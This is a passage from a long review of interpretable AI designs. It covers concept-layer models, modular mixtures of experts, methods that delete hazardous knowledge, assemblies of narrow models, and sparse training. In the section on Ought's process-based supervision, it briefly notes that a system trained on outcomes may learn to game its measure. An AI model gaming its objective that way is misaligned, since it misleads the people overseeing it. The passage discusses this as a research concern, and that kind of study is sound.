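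Steering initially worked less well than the design suggests. The company tested 72 random concepts and had a language model score each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for concept expression and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, which is better overall. About a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active however strongly the engineers steered towards them.

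The model had not been trained with this kind of steering, so the company added four short training phases that included it, using text with concepts labeled token by token. Steering then scored 1.25 and 1.06, and the harmonic mean of the two scores rose from 1.02 to 1.15, about what prompting had reached before the extra training (1.16). In a small trial, the extra phases left other test scores roughly unchanged. Making the concepts part of the computation was not enough by itself to make them good controls.

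### The scaling study

The main evidence on how the concept module affects performance comes from four families of small models: left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the module. Ismail and colleagues had compared three sizes of each in their earlier post. For the technical report, Guide Labs trained four to six sizes of model at each of four compute budgets per family and estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget. Lines through these estimates show how quickly each family improves with more compute. Guide Labs interprets the lines as parallel, with the models without the module performing slightly better.

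The gap is likely to stay small because the module's share of the weights shrinks as models grow. With the list of concepts fixed, the module grows in proportion to the network's width, while the transformer grows with its depth and the square of its width. At the smallest size, about 9 million weights, the module holds 89% of all the weights. At Steerling's size it holds about 4%, or roughly 300 million weights, and in the largest models it would hold under 1%.

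But Guide Labs wants to reach millions of concepts. At its current width, Steerling uses 8,192 weights to store each known concept, so a million would need about 8 billion weights, as many as the whole model has now. The company would have to compress them, as it already does for unknown concepts.

The fitted lines are less tidy than the conclusion:

| Family | Fall in loss for ten times the compute | Fitted loss with unlimited compute |
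|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, opaque | 13% | 1.857 |
| Left-to-right, with concepts | 15% | 1.193 |
| Diffusion, opaque | 11% | 2.658 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 15% | 1.942 |

Losses can be compared within each kind of model but not between the two kinds. Taken literally, the table implies that the interpretable models improve faster and would end up far better at predicting text than the opaque ones. The company does not claim this. It explains that the smallest interpretable models do badly because the module takes up so much of them, and that larger ones catch up quickly as its share shrinks, which makes the trend look steeper than it should.

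This is plausible, but it also weakens the evidence for a constant gap. A burden that shrinks with scale could hide a penalty that grows with scale, and the study covers too narrow a range to separate them. The company describes its range as three orders of magnitude, but the budgets it lists for the four families run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. It trained models both with and without concepts over only a tenfold range. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and there is no comparable opaque model to measure it against. The safest conclusion is that the gap did not widen over the range measured.

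The company also used the small diffusion models to forecast Steerling's loss. The forecast was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close for such a large jump in scale, since a simple straight-line extrapolation gave 2.25. This shows that developers can use small interpretable models to plan a large one, but not how well an opaque model would have done with the same compute. Even a gap of 0.11 in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute.

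Guide Labs makes a bolder claim about readability, which it measured in four ways: how well the module detects labelled concepts, how separate the known and unknown concepts are, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name. All four improved with compute in both kinds of model, though the results were noisy, and the fitted curves explained 50% to 73% of the variation. Steerling did better than forecast on separation and slightly worse on the last two measures. These measures cover only the concept module, so they support the claim that the module scales well, but not that the whole model becomes easier to understand.

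### Steerling's test scores

The company compared Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven standard tests of common sense, science, general knowledge and mathematics. The table gives the average score and the scores on two of the tests. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, where guessing would score 25%, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
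|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

Guide Labs concludes that Steerling is within about 10% of these models on average, and ahead of those with comparable compute. The 10% figure is about right. Steerling is ahead of Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but it is about ten points behind LLaDA, which also used comparable compute. LLaDA is also the model most similar to Steerling, because it is a diffusion model of the same size, though it has no concept module.

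Steerling's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Without it, Steerling averages 52.9, against 54.0 for Llama 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Steerling scored only 14.0 on GSM8K after its main training run. The company then trained it on another 150 billion tokens, with double the mathematics, and the score rose to 44.4. That is a sensible way to train a model, but the gain came from the data, not the concept module.

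Differences in data affect the other comparisons too. Steerling learned mostly from a filtered collection of web text, which the company picked because it gave the best results among public collections of its size. Almost half of the collection's tokens were synthetic questions and answers made from the same documents. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and its developers had older data and methods. Steerling's better data would make the concept module seem to reduce performance less than it does.

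Other differences put Steerling at a disadvantage. It used less compute than every rival, and the company made a mistake in its diffusion training. It gradually raised the share of hidden tokens to about 80%, because this had looked slightly better in small trials. At full scale, the MMLU score peaked halfway through and then fell by about a quarter. The extra training raised it from 29.8 to 46.4, but the model might have done better without the mistake. Some of the 19-point gap to Llama 3 8B is therefore not due to concepts.

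The existing scores show that a model with a concept layer can be about as capable as a 2023 open model of its size, which is far beyond what anyone could do with a scorecard. Measuring how much capability the layer takes away would require a comparison with an 8-billion-weight diffusion model trained on the same data and schedule without it. One of the company's own trials suggests that keeping the residual limits the loss, because a version without it lost too much capability.

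### Readable language models without a list of concepts

Other designers have tried to avoid the labelling. Backpack language models, from 2023, give every word several fixed lists of numbers, one for each of its senses. "Bank" might have one sense to do with money and another to do with rivers. To predict the next word, the model adds up the senses of the words so far, using weights that depend on the context and are never negative. An engineer can see which senses made a prediction more likely, and can edit a sense to change how the model treats that word everywhere. But according to Gao and colleagues, adding up fixed senses may not capture meanings that arise from combinations of words, such as "hot dog".

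The Prototype Transformer, a design from 2026, changes the attention mechanism. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. The new design passes information through a set of learned lists of numbers, called prototypes, and its computation grows only in proportion to the length. Its designers report that some prototypes came to stand for concepts people can name, such as "woman", without anyone labelling them. They also report that the design scales well and performs well at generating text and on standard language tests.

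Nobody can choose in advance what a prototype will mean, so the design is less predictable than Steerling's list of 33,732 labels. But its efficiency on long texts matters more for tipping research, because developers might adopt it for that reason and would then get some readability without giving anything up.

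## The case for dividing a network into separable parts

Developers have already adopted one modular design, the mixture of experts, because it is efficient. Some researchers want its parts to correspond to things that people recognise. If a network kept its knowledge of virology in one known set of weights and its French in another, an engineer could study the virology part on its own, retrain it on newer papers without disturbing the French, or delete it before publishing the model. The engineer would not have to follow the whole calculation. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues argue in *Gradient Routing* (2024) that controlling a few critical properties, such as whether a model holds hazardous information, might be enough for safety. This is a more modest aim than Rudin's, since an engineer can know where an ability is stored without knowing how it works.

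### How a mixture of experts handles a token

In each layer of a transformer, attention collects information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that block with many parallel ones, and its router works as follows:

1. The router multiplies the token's hidden state x by a matrix of learned weights, which gives every expert a score sᵢ.
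2. It keeps the K highest scores and ignores the other experts.
3. It turns the scores it kept into shares that add up to 1, using gᵢ = e^sᵢ / Σ e^sⱼ.
4. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs in those proportions: y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

Suppose a router gives four experts scores of 2.0, 1.1, 0.3 and −0.5, and K is 2. Only the top two experts run, with weights of 0.71 and 0.29. The next layer has its own router and experts, so its selection is separate.

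In a mixture-of-experts model, the compute per token depends on how many experts run, not how many exist. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) studies Command A+, an open model from Cohere. The model has 218 billion weights but uses about 25 billion for any one token, because each layer runs 8 of its 128 experts plus one that is always on. A developer gets the capacity of a large network with compute closer to that of a small one, and each expert is an ordinary dense block that suits existing chips.

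### Why an ordinary expert has no subject

The router learns whatever division of labour lowers the loss, and nothing pushes it towards divisions that people would recognise. Developers also usually add a penalty that spreads tokens evenly across experts so that no chip sits idle, which makes it harder for an expert to specialise in a rare subject. With only a few dozen experts per layer, each has to cover many unrelated topics, and superposition can still occur inside it.

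In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) looked for specialised experts in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model. They counted an expert as specialised if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly for one exam subject as for any other. They found none across 14 subjects.

Single neurons look more promising than whole experts as separable parts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested how well one neuron could detect a concept. One neuron was often nearly as good as many in mixtures of experts, while it was usually much worse in dense models. Routing therefore seems to reduce superposition even when that isn't a training goal. But this evidence comes from probes, which don't test whether the network uses what the neuron tracks.

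### Fewer active neurons, or many more experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, found in small chess-playing models that neurons were easier to interpret when a layer had more of them and fewer were active at once. A mixture of experts is already roughly like this, because its experts together are equivalent to one very wide layer with most neurons switched off. Their MoE-X design increases this sparsity by setting negative activations to zero, which cuts the number of active neurons in the two chosen experts from about 4,091 to 166 out of 4,096. Its router also picks the experts likely to activate the fewest neurons. It estimates this from statistics of the experts' weights, because running every expert to count active neurons would lose the computational savings of using only a few.

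Chess is a convenient test because the true position is known. When models were scored from 0 to 1 on how well the board could be reconstructed from their neurons, MoE-X reached 0.84, an ordinary mixture of experts 0.73 and a dense network 0.61. The three had almost identical losses and the same number of active weights.

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text, with 180 million and 555 million active weights, and report that it beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, though the GPT-2 models had only 124 million and 354 million weights. An ordinary mixture of experts of the same size is a fairer baseline, and it predicted text better than MoE-X in five of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. MoE-X therefore seems to predict text almost as well as an ordinary mixture of experts, but these models are far smaller than any commercial model.

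Monet, the design by Park and colleagues, has 262,144 tiny experts in every layer, so that each can specialise narrowly. Storing them separately would take too much memory, so Monet stores 512 lower halves and 512 upper halves and combines any lower half with any upper one, which gives 512 × 512 experts. Nobody labels the experts, but some came to match recognisable topics. One responds to the names of US states. Two others respond to the letters "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian".

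Park and colleagues trained Monet models with up to 4.1 billion weights. On eight standard tests, the better of Monet's two versions averaged 51.1%, compared with 52.0% for a conventional model with 3.8 billion weights trained on the same data. With five worked examples in each prompt, the gap was 1.7 points. They reasonably call these results competitive, but the conventional model scored higher at every size they tried.

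### Deleting Python

Park and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-weight Monet on computer code, found the experts that the router favoured for one programming language, and deleted them. They then tested the model on programming problems in six languages and measured pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a problem works. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Language tested | After deleting the Python experts | After deleting the Java experts |
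|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −5.3 |
| Java | +0.6 | −20.4 |
| C++ | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| JavaScript | −1.6 | −2.6 |
| Lua | −2.9 | −0.7 |
| PHP | −0.8 | +0.2 |

The model lost much of its Python ability and kept nearly all of its other abilities. Other deletions were less effective. Removing the JavaScript experts lowered the JavaScript score by only 9.1 points, and removing the biology experts from a general version of Monet lowered its score on biology questions by 4.7 points. A model of that size scores only about ten points above guessing on the full exam, so it had little knowledge of biology to lose.

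Dividing a network into separable experts does not guarantee that each expert is interpretable. In Yang and colleagues' chess test, the two versions of Monet scored 0.53 and 0.48, below the dense network. They suspect that experts built from shared halves cannot work independently. Yang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own design, but others building on Monet have similar worries. *Interpretable by Construction*, a status report on Monet-like models, says that pools of experts specialise in code or biomedical text without supervision, but that it has not shown that each expert has one meaning. A commenter explains that if one expert alone means "dog" and another alone means "cat", the two together could mean "bird", which no one could tell by looking at either expert separately.

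### Choosing where the knowledge goes

Developers can use gradient routing to impose useful divisions on a network rather than hoping they appear. In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. Gradient routing limits which weights each text can change. For example, a developer might let text about viruses change only a reserved group of neurons, then delete those neurons after training.

The argument for routing labelled virology text, rather than leaving it out of training, is that labels are never complete. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model, with 28 million weights, on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed this ability more effectively than leaving out the labelled stories did. They attribute this to "absorption", in which the reserved neurons, once they have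 learned about forests, also help to predict the unlabelled forest stories, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn about forests.

Routing damaged the model's other abilities in proportion to the amount of text routed. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, deleting the virology neurons raised the loss on general text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on virology text. Brief retraining repaired most of the damage on general text. Cloud and colleagues then tried to reteach virology with two examples, after which the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text.

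Later versions do less harm. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia with less damage to other subjects than filtering out the biology articles caused. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) added a small module for each sensitive subject beside a large core in every layer. In its method, GRAM, the label on a text determines which module the text trains, and the developer later chooses which modules to switch on, so there is no learned router.

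The compute ratio measures each ability as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a test on children's stories, GRAM's ratio for general stories was 0.94, an effective-compute penalty of about 1.06. For a topic whose module was switched off, the ratio was 0.61, slightly below the 0.65 of a model that had never seen the topic. Both ratios are this high because most of what it takes to predict a story is general English.

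GRAM came close to matching five models, each trained only on its permitted subjects, on real text about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training those five models took five times as much compute as training GRAM. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, those with a subject removed fell further behind on that subject but kept their general ability. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether this continues in the largest models, or whether the separation survives the training that follows pretraining.

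### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods require training from the beginning, but REX, the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), starts with a finished mixture of experts. It copies the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text can change only the copies, and general text can change only the originals, with the copies switched off. The hazardous knowledge in the originals fades because nothing reinforces it, and extra penalties teach the router to route the two kinds of text separately. The developer can then delete the copies before publishing the model and keep the full version for authorised users.

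In Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion weights, deleting the copies lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the score on a general exam by less than 3. Some of the hazardous knowledge remained in the old experts and in shared parts such as attention, so Jin and colleagues also used a conventional method to suppress it. The model then scored 32.4% on the biology test, not far above guessing.

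They then trained it further on ordinary data, as people who download open models often do. The score rose to 42.8%. After the same training, a model cleaned only by the conventional method went from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%. This is the best evidence that putting knowledge in a separate place makes it harder to recover than suppressing it does, though it comes from the team that designed REX.

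### Experts trained by different people

*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses modules to let organisations contribute to a model without handing over their data. A hospital, for instance, could train an expert module on its own records and share only the weights. The model combines these experts with one trained on public data, without joint training, and routes inputs to them by subject. Users can leave out any expert whose data they lack permission to use.

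Ai2 reports that adding the separate experts improved results by 41% on average, and that the model beat an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same compute. The seven specialised datasets were realistic stand-ins for closed ones. On these figures, modularity does not reduce performance, and data owners have a reason to want it. They can control whether an expert runs, but the expert is as opaque as any other dense block.

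### Whether abilities stay in one place

The main objection is that useful abilities spread across a network, so deleting one part either leaves much of an ability intact or damages others. Salomone and colleagues tested this on Command A+. For each of three languages and three skills, they listed in advance the 16 experts that the router most favoured, then switched them off. They counted a group as a module only if switching it off damaged its own language or skill more than switching off random groups of 16 did, and damaged each of the others no more than a third as much as its own.

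Only Arabic clearly passed. Removing the Arabic experts raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 and on English by 0.43. Removing the Spanish experts raised the loss on Spanish by 1.29 and on Arabic by 0.43, almost exactly a third as much. Removing the maths experts cut the score on maths problems by 16 points and on a general exam by 11, but these tests had only 25 and 80 questions. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates easily because it has its own script and vocabulary, while maths, code and general reasoning rely on shared parts of the model. They studied one model closely, and the same routing analysis found much clearer groups in another, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

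Proponents can reply that nobody trained Command A+ to keep its abilities apart. GRAM and REX do train for separation and achieve it, but only for bodies of knowledge, such as virology, and the objection is strongest for skills. Cloud and colleagues did separate two behaviours, but in an agent that learned to walk to one of two squares on a five-by-five grid, a much simpler task than separating reasoning from deception in a language model. They also concede that where two abilities depend on the same computation, removing one may necessarily harm the other, and they claim only that routing can make this trade-off less severe. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, for example, is ordinary biology.

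### Starting from what industry already trains

Developers that already train mixtures of experts have the parts and the router, whereas a concept layer would be an addition that their models don't need. REX has worked on three mixture-of-experts models after pretraining was finished. Developers also have a commercial motive, since one training run could produce a full version for vetted customers and a restricted one for everyone else.

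The designs differ in how much additional change they require. MoE-X and Monet change the experts and the router, which developers have tuned for performance, and Roland and colleagues expect that leading developers may want to avoid GRAM's complexity. REX is the easiest to add, but it only makes chosen knowledge removable and leaves the experts as hard to interpret as before. Industry could therefore widely adopt modular networks for its own good reasons without making research on interpretable ones more attractive.

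## The case for legible systems assembled from narrow models and tools

If a network is trained in separable parts, developers can delete one of them, but the parts still pass each other long lists of numbers that nobody can easily read. Separate models and programs can instead pass text and figures that people can read. Supporters argue that people can understand such a system from how its parts connect, even if each model is a black box. Similarly, a hospital can trace a wrong blood result to a faulty machine without anyone on the ward knowing how the machine works.

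### Services instead of one general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) analyzes advanced AI by how people develop it and what it does, and objects to the usual picture of a single mind pursuing goals. AI research and development consists of tasks that AI can increasingly perform. If developers automate enough of these tasks, they can make new services on demand, and the growing collection of services can do what a general agent would have done. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services, and under it an agent that plans and acts for itself is one optional product among many.

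He presented the idea mostly as a description of where AI was going, and only partly as a recommendation, in his slides for a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. Four years later he thought the idea fitted events quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected.

### Supervising steps instead of results

Ought (2022), which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, reached a similar design because of a worry about training. It contrasts training a whole system on its final results (outcome-based) with breaking the task into steps that people understand and supervising the reasoning at each step (process-based).

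Ought gives the example of developers building an AI business adviser. They could train it on profits, so that it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to propose decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, and give the supervisor AI tools for examining them. Ought prefers the second approach, partly because some tasks, such as long-range forecasting and theoretical research, have no results to train on. The other reason is that a system trained on a measure of success may learn to game the measure, which could be catastrophic if the system is very capable.

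Ought places Drexler's services between process-based and outcome-based systems, because each service has a clear role but its developers train it on outcomes. One reply to Ought's post said that people have limited time for supervision, and might do better to spend it specifying the desired outcome than designing complicated processes.

### Small models for narrow jobs

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 position paper by NVIDIA researchers, argues for small models mostly on the basis of cost. It counts a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights. An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search. The paper points out that most of these steps are repetitive and narrow, yet companies usually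 send all of them to one large general model.

A model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Engineers can retrain it for a new task with a few hours of chip time. They can also train it to produce only one output format, which makes it less likely to break the program that reads its output. The researchers who argue for small models would keep large ones for open-ended conversation and general reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, divides the work between small and large models in much the same way.

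A company that wants to copy incomes from payslips needs only a model with a low enough error rate. A small model could therefore be good enough even if a large model of the same generation will always understand language better, which is an objection the paper records. It is less certain that small models reach that error rate, because most of the paper's evidence on their ability comes from their developers.

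A model with a narrow job is easier to test, because engineers can list the kinds of input it will receive and count its mistakes. A small network isn't necessarily readable, though, since nobody can follow even 7 billion weights.

### A loan application, part by part

The lender's system sketched in the introduction shows how much people can check. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments, including the new loan, would exceed 43% (an invented figure) of regular monthly income.

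| Step | Part | What an auditor can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in eight fields from the applicant's documents | Language model | Each field, against the document | Why the model chose that figure |
| Work out the debt ratio | Calculator | The whole calculation | Nothing |
| Estimate the risk of default | Scorecard | The points for each fact | How outside agencies produced their scores |
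| Apply the 43% limit and the legal rules | Rule engine | Each rule and its result | Nothing |
| Write the decision letter | Language model | Whether the letter matches the recorded result | Why the model chose those words |

An applicant would owe $1,840 a month. Her payslip shows $4,600, which includes a one-off bonus of $600. The extractor enters $4,600, so the calculator finds that she would owe 40% of her income, and the rule engine lets the application through. With the correct income of $4,000, the figure would be 46% and the rule engine would refuse the application.

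An auditor who compares the field with the payslip will find this mistake in a minute, and can then put in the right figure, rerun the later steps and see the decision change. But nobody can find out why the extractor counted the bonus, or whether it will do so again when an employer changes the layout of its payslips. The lender can only check a sample and estimate how often such mistakes happen. Small errors add up here, as they do in COMPAS surveys. If the extractor gets each field right 99% of the time, up to about 8% of applications will contain at least one wrong figure.

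Now suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a language model that reads the whole file and returns "high risk" with a paragraph of reasons. The system has as many parts as before and keeps as full a log, but the decision now happens inside an opaque model, and the paragraph is a post-hoc explanation. Assembling a system from narrow models and tools makes it understandable only if people keep the important decisions out of the language models.

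### Where splitting a task helps and where it hurts

Researchers have mostly tested a related design, in which several copies of a general model divide up a task and send each other messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four such designs, giving each the same tools and total number of steps. The comparison used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The last column shows the change from the single agent's score, from the worst of the four designs to the best.

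| Task | Single agent's success | Change from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. Success rose to 63.1%. The planning tasks had no such independent parts. A single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and moving the stone into place. The split system had one agent handle the recipe, another check an inventory that all of them could see, and a third do the crafting. The four designs took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent, which left less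 room for reasoning under a fixed budget.

Splitting made almost no difference on average across all six sets (−0.3%). It tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences there mean little.

Multi-agent designs in which a coordinator or the other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while a design without such checks made 4.6% more. This supports the idea behind process-based supervision, although the checkers were language models.

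*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with six published multi-agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On 3,302 questions from ten standard tests, the single agent scored 76.7%. One design, which rewrites its own agents' instructions, scored 79.7% but used 27% more tokens. The other five scored between 67.9% and 74.9%.

Jarvis is the design most like the lender's system. Its planner divides a task into subtasks and assigns each to an executor. It scored only 69.3% on the standard tests. But on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching, reading files and using tools, it scored 46.7% against the single agent's 37.6%, and used 28% fewer tokens. This was a single run, and the gap is 15 tasks. The GAIA result fits the pattern in Kim and colleagues' results, where splitting up the work helps when the task has separable parts.

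Many reported gains from splitting work among models come from extra computation. If five agents discuss a question, the fair comparison is with one model that answers it several times and takes the majority answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies this way and found 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared against repeated answers. On average, the multi-agent systems were about four points behind baselines that used repeated answers or matched resources. He notes that six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average doesn't describe the whole literature. Small gains can also be noise. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) found no detectable benefit from two ways of coordinating agents, though with only 8 to 17 informative comparisons it could have missed a modest one.

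These studies are weak evidence against the systems that Drexler and the NVIDIA researchers have in mind. They test general models that talk to each other, whereas the lender's system joins a specialised extractor to ordinary software, which should do arithmetic better than a group of language models. The studies do show that dividing up a task does not reliably improve performance, so supporters of this approach need another reason for it, such as lower cost or the ability to check the steps.

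### What gets lost between the parts

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why messages can hurt. Let C be everything a single agent can see, M the messages that one part writes from C for the next, and Y the correct answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anyone who has C could write M and carry on from there, so the best possible guess from C is at least as good as the best possible guess from M. In the lender's system, the eight fields may omit that a missed payment fell during a stay in hospital. No later step can recover that fact.

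The inequality applies to a perfect reader, but real models make poor use of long or messy inputs, so Tran and Kiela tested both cases. On questions that require several linked facts, with reasoning limited to 1,000 tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8%, while five multi-agent designs averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, most of the multi-agent designs had caught up, but a pipeline that passes work from one step to the next was still about four points behind.

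The pipeline did clearly better than the single agent when 70% of the input was replaced with random tokens, but the single agent stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences on similar topics were added instead. Long tasks probably resemble the second case more than the first, since an agent's history fills up with stale but mostly legible material. This is relevant to the objection that general agents will win on long tasks because they keep everything in view, but none of these experiments ran for hours, so they can't settle it.

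Agents also fail to share what they know. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 kinds of puzzle that one model could usually solve when it had all the information. They then gave two copies of the model half the information each and let them talk. Success rates fell by about half for the weakest of the 11 models, and by less for stronger ones. Agents invented facts, failed to ask for what they lacked, failed to combine the two halves, and accepted a partner's answer without recomputing it. Instructions aimed at these four failures recovered a substantial part of the loss.

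This would presumably affect small models most, which counts against the NVIDIA researchers' proposal. The lender avoids the problem by having a program pass the fields along, so no model has to decide what to mention.

A 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues found similar kinds of failure in seven popular multi-agent frameworks. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the study sorted the failures into 14 types, including vague roles, conflicting assumptions, faulty checks and stopping too early, and concluded that better prompts alone would not fix them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports failure rates of 41% to 87% from that work, but these mean little without the rate for a single agent on the same tasks.

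Readable messages at least help people find such failures. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final one on 371 arithmetic problems in one multi-agent design. The discussion turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into correct ones. In one case, the agents' messages still contained the correct answer, but the final output did not.

### Whether the messages explain the answer

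A log of messages explains a result only if the messages caused it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five copies of a small open model debate exam questions for three rounds, then repeating the debate with every message replaced by one about a different question. Accuracy was 56.7% with the real messages and 55.0% with the irrelevant ones. An auditor who read the real debate would have learned very little about why the system gave its answers.

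In a harder version, each agent saw shared evidence that favoured a wrong choice and a private part of the evidence for the right one. Agents that debated scored 18.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while agents given irrelevant messages scored 24.8%. A single call to the same model with all the evidence scored 92.5%. The agents all shared their full private evidence in only 6% of cases. The model has 8 billion weights, and a stronger one would probably do better, but the NVIDIA researchers recommend models of this size.

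The lender's calculator receives only the figures, so changing the income field has to change the ratio. The debating agents, by contrast, could each see the whole exam question and answer it without help. So a message reliably explains a result when the next part can reach that result only through the message. This arrangement also loses the most information, because the next part cannot recover anything the message omits. Designers of concept bottlenecks face the same tradeoff when they decide whether to let information bypass the concepts.

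### What these systems do to research

Companies already build systems of this kind because they are useful, so the systems don't need subsidies. But their success mostly adds to the demand for opaque models. When a better language model comes out, the lender can use it as the extractor and get better results without any progress in readable models. The people who build these systems therefore have good reason to want research on opaque models to continue.

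Switching to small models would redirect spending, but not necessarily towards models that people can read. The NVIDIA researchers suggest recording the calls that agents make to a language model and using them to train small specialists. These specialists would inherit the general model's abilities and remain just as opaque. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of the small model families the researchers cite on text generated by a much larger model. The researchers also acknowledge that the industry has already invested an estimated $57 billion in the infrastructure that serves large models.

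Modular systems give interpretable models a place to compete. In a modular lending system, a new scorecard has to beat only the component that estimates risk, and the lender can try it without rebuilding anything else. Interpretable models have worse prospects for reading documents. A lender that can check an extractor's output against a payslip has less reason to pay for an interpretable extractor, so a legible system can weaken the market for interpretable models.

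The legibility may not last either, unless customers or regulators insist on it. Communicating in text takes models a lot of time and compute, and Kim and colleagues suggest that sharing internal activations directly could avoid much of this. The system would still have separate parts, but people could no longer read what passed between them.

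## The case that a fully readable network costs too much to reach the frontier

Concept layers, separable experts and systems of narrow models all leave a large part of the computation opaque. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a transformer readable down to single connections. They succeeded with small models on simple tasks, but this took a very large amount of compute.

### Training a network with very few connections

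Weight-sparse training leaves each neuron with a few dozen connections instead of thousands, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons. Gao and colleagues start with a transformer much like GPT-2 and all its weights free to change. The training program then repeats three steps:

1. It adjusts every weight to improve the model's predictions, as in ordinary training, including weights that are currently zero.
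2. In each matrix of weights, it keeps those furthest from zero and sets the others to zero.
3. It slightly lowers the number it will keep next time, until it reaches the target about halfway through training.

Suppose a tiny matrix has four weights, 0.90, −0.40, 0 and 0, and only two may be nonzero. An update changes them to 0.88, −0.25, 0.30 and −0.01. The program keeps the two largest, 0.88 and 0.30, and sets the others to zero. The third connection has replaced the second, so training chooses which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

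In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers recovered some of the lost ability by giving the network many more neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. They also added one dense component, a table of how strongly each token predicts the next, because people can read it and the sparse weights then don't have to memorise common pairs.

The models learned only from Python code written by other OpenAI models. Part of it was deliberately simple and repetitive, to make interesting circuits appear in small models. This code is much easier to learn than the web text used to train Steerling and Monet.

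### Pruning to the smallest circuit

Nobody can read millions of connections at once, so Gao and colleagues studied one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it must decide whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

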